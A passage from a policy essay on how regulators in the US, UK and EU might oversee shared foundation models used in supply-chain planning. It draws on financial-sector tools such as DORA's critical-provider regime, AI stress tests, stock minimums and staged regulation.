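The United States has no equivalent law covering all three sectors. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for firms to report major cyber incidents, which don't include bad forecasts. Food regulators focus mainly on contamination, and chemical safety rules mainly cover fires, explosions and toxic releases. Some agencies do collect or act on supply information. Large railways send the Surface Transportation Board weekly performance figures, which could reveal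 congestion. Waterworks can ask the federal government to certify that they urgently need a treatment chemical, and the government can then order a supplier to deliver it, which helps after a shortage has begun.

Britain's network security regulations cover transport and drinking water but not food or chemicals. The government introduced a bill in November 2025 that would let regulators designate critical suppliers to the services these regulations protect. The Agriculture Act 2020 allows ministers to require information from firms in the food supply chain for purposes that include managing risk. Defra might be able to use that power to build a register of the models these firms use, but the power would not let Defra change any firm's orders.

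### What would transfer from finance

Financial supervisors can oversee technology suppliers directly. The EU named 19 critical providers in November 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SAP but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Supervisors can inspect the named providers' premises and require annual risk analyses. The initial staff is about 30 for all 19 providers, plus help from national authorities, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

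Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. It designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, in July 2026. It added five more companies in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), wrote in a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that a model provider could also be designated if an interruption to its service would threaten financial stability.

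These powers mostly concern whether a service keeps running. British regulators oversee critical third parties only for "the resilience of the services they provide", according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Cecchetti and colleagues criticise DORA on similar grounds, because it aims to keep critical providers resilient but doesn't consider the systemic risks those providers create. A model that never went offline but gave every bank the same bad advice could satisfy both regimes.

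Stress testing has the same weakness so far. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that a committee of British MPs called for AI-specific tests in January 2026. The Bank of England will include advanced AI in a 2027 exercise, but Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes it as a test of cyber incidents and disruption. Work on shared decisions is at an earlier stage. Breeden wrote that the Bank was developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when trading agents might herd.

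A register and the power to inspect critical providers would transfer to supply chains with few changes. Supervisors would need to include planning software vendors and examine planning decisions as well as outages. SAP is already on the EU's list of critical providers, but DORA covers only its services to financial firms.

Minimum stock requirements would be a rough counterpart to bank capital requirements. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and Cecchetti and colleagues think the required amounts may need to change as AI spreads. Supply chains absorb mistakes with stock, such as the chips that Toyota's suppliers held. A government could require waterworks to hold a minimum stock of chlorine, but not supermarkets to hold one of lettuce, which spoils. It would also have to let firms use the stock in a crisis, or they would all need to order more at the worst time to stay above the minimum.

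Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest that AI providers should bear some of the losses their products cause. This would be hard to arrange in supply chains. A grocer could claim for its own wasted milk, but the greatest harm might fall on a waterworks or hospital that had no contract with the model's provider. Someone would also need the records in the register to prove which model caused the shortage.

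No single body supervises a whole supply chain. A solvent shortage might involve chemical producers, hauliers and food factories, each with its own regulator. One of those regulators would need the authority to run a joint test and see all the results.

Oversight would also need staff who don't depend entirely on the technology they are checking. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that financial supervisors develop their own AI where possible, because relying on commercial tools could leave them dependent on what the industry tells them. They compare this risk to the period before 2008, when banks often understood complex investments far better than their supervisors did.

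Few food regulators could afford to build a foundation model. They could still calculate the best orders with ordinary software and have port staff and plant operators write the stress-test scenarios. If a regulator wrote the scenarios and marked the answers with the same model family it was testing, it could overlook the mistakes it was trying to find.

How to fund oversight is unsettled even in finance. British regulators are seeking views until January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). In food, charging large vendors and model providers would spare small shops the cost at first, although vendors might pass it on in their prices.

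### Acting before an incident

No foundation model is known to have caused a supply-chain shortage, so firms can reasonably object to paying for a remedy now. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that regulating too early can slow useful innovation, while waiting too long can make risks harder to control. They recommend introducing rules in stages. For finance, they think existing tools are probably sufficient if adjusted, although the concentration of providers and similarity of models may require more fundamental changes.

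Nagaraj and Lee favour limiting dependence on a shared model in advance. In their mathematical model, this is the only effective remedy, because monitoring can't reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. That result assumes that no review can stop the harmful action in time. Many supply orders don't fit this assumption, because a buyer can cancel them for hours or days after placing them. The assumption fits better once a ship has sailed or a chemical plant has shut down.

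A supervisor could therefore start with easily reversed measures that produce information. It might ask vendors for a register covering a few essential products, then run a voluntary stress test with the customers of one supplier. Compulsory limits would need stronger grounds, such as a scenario in which the firms' orders overwhelm a supplier that could have handled correct orders. In the invented test, the ambiguous strike notice would meet that condition, but the correctly forecast rise in demand would not.
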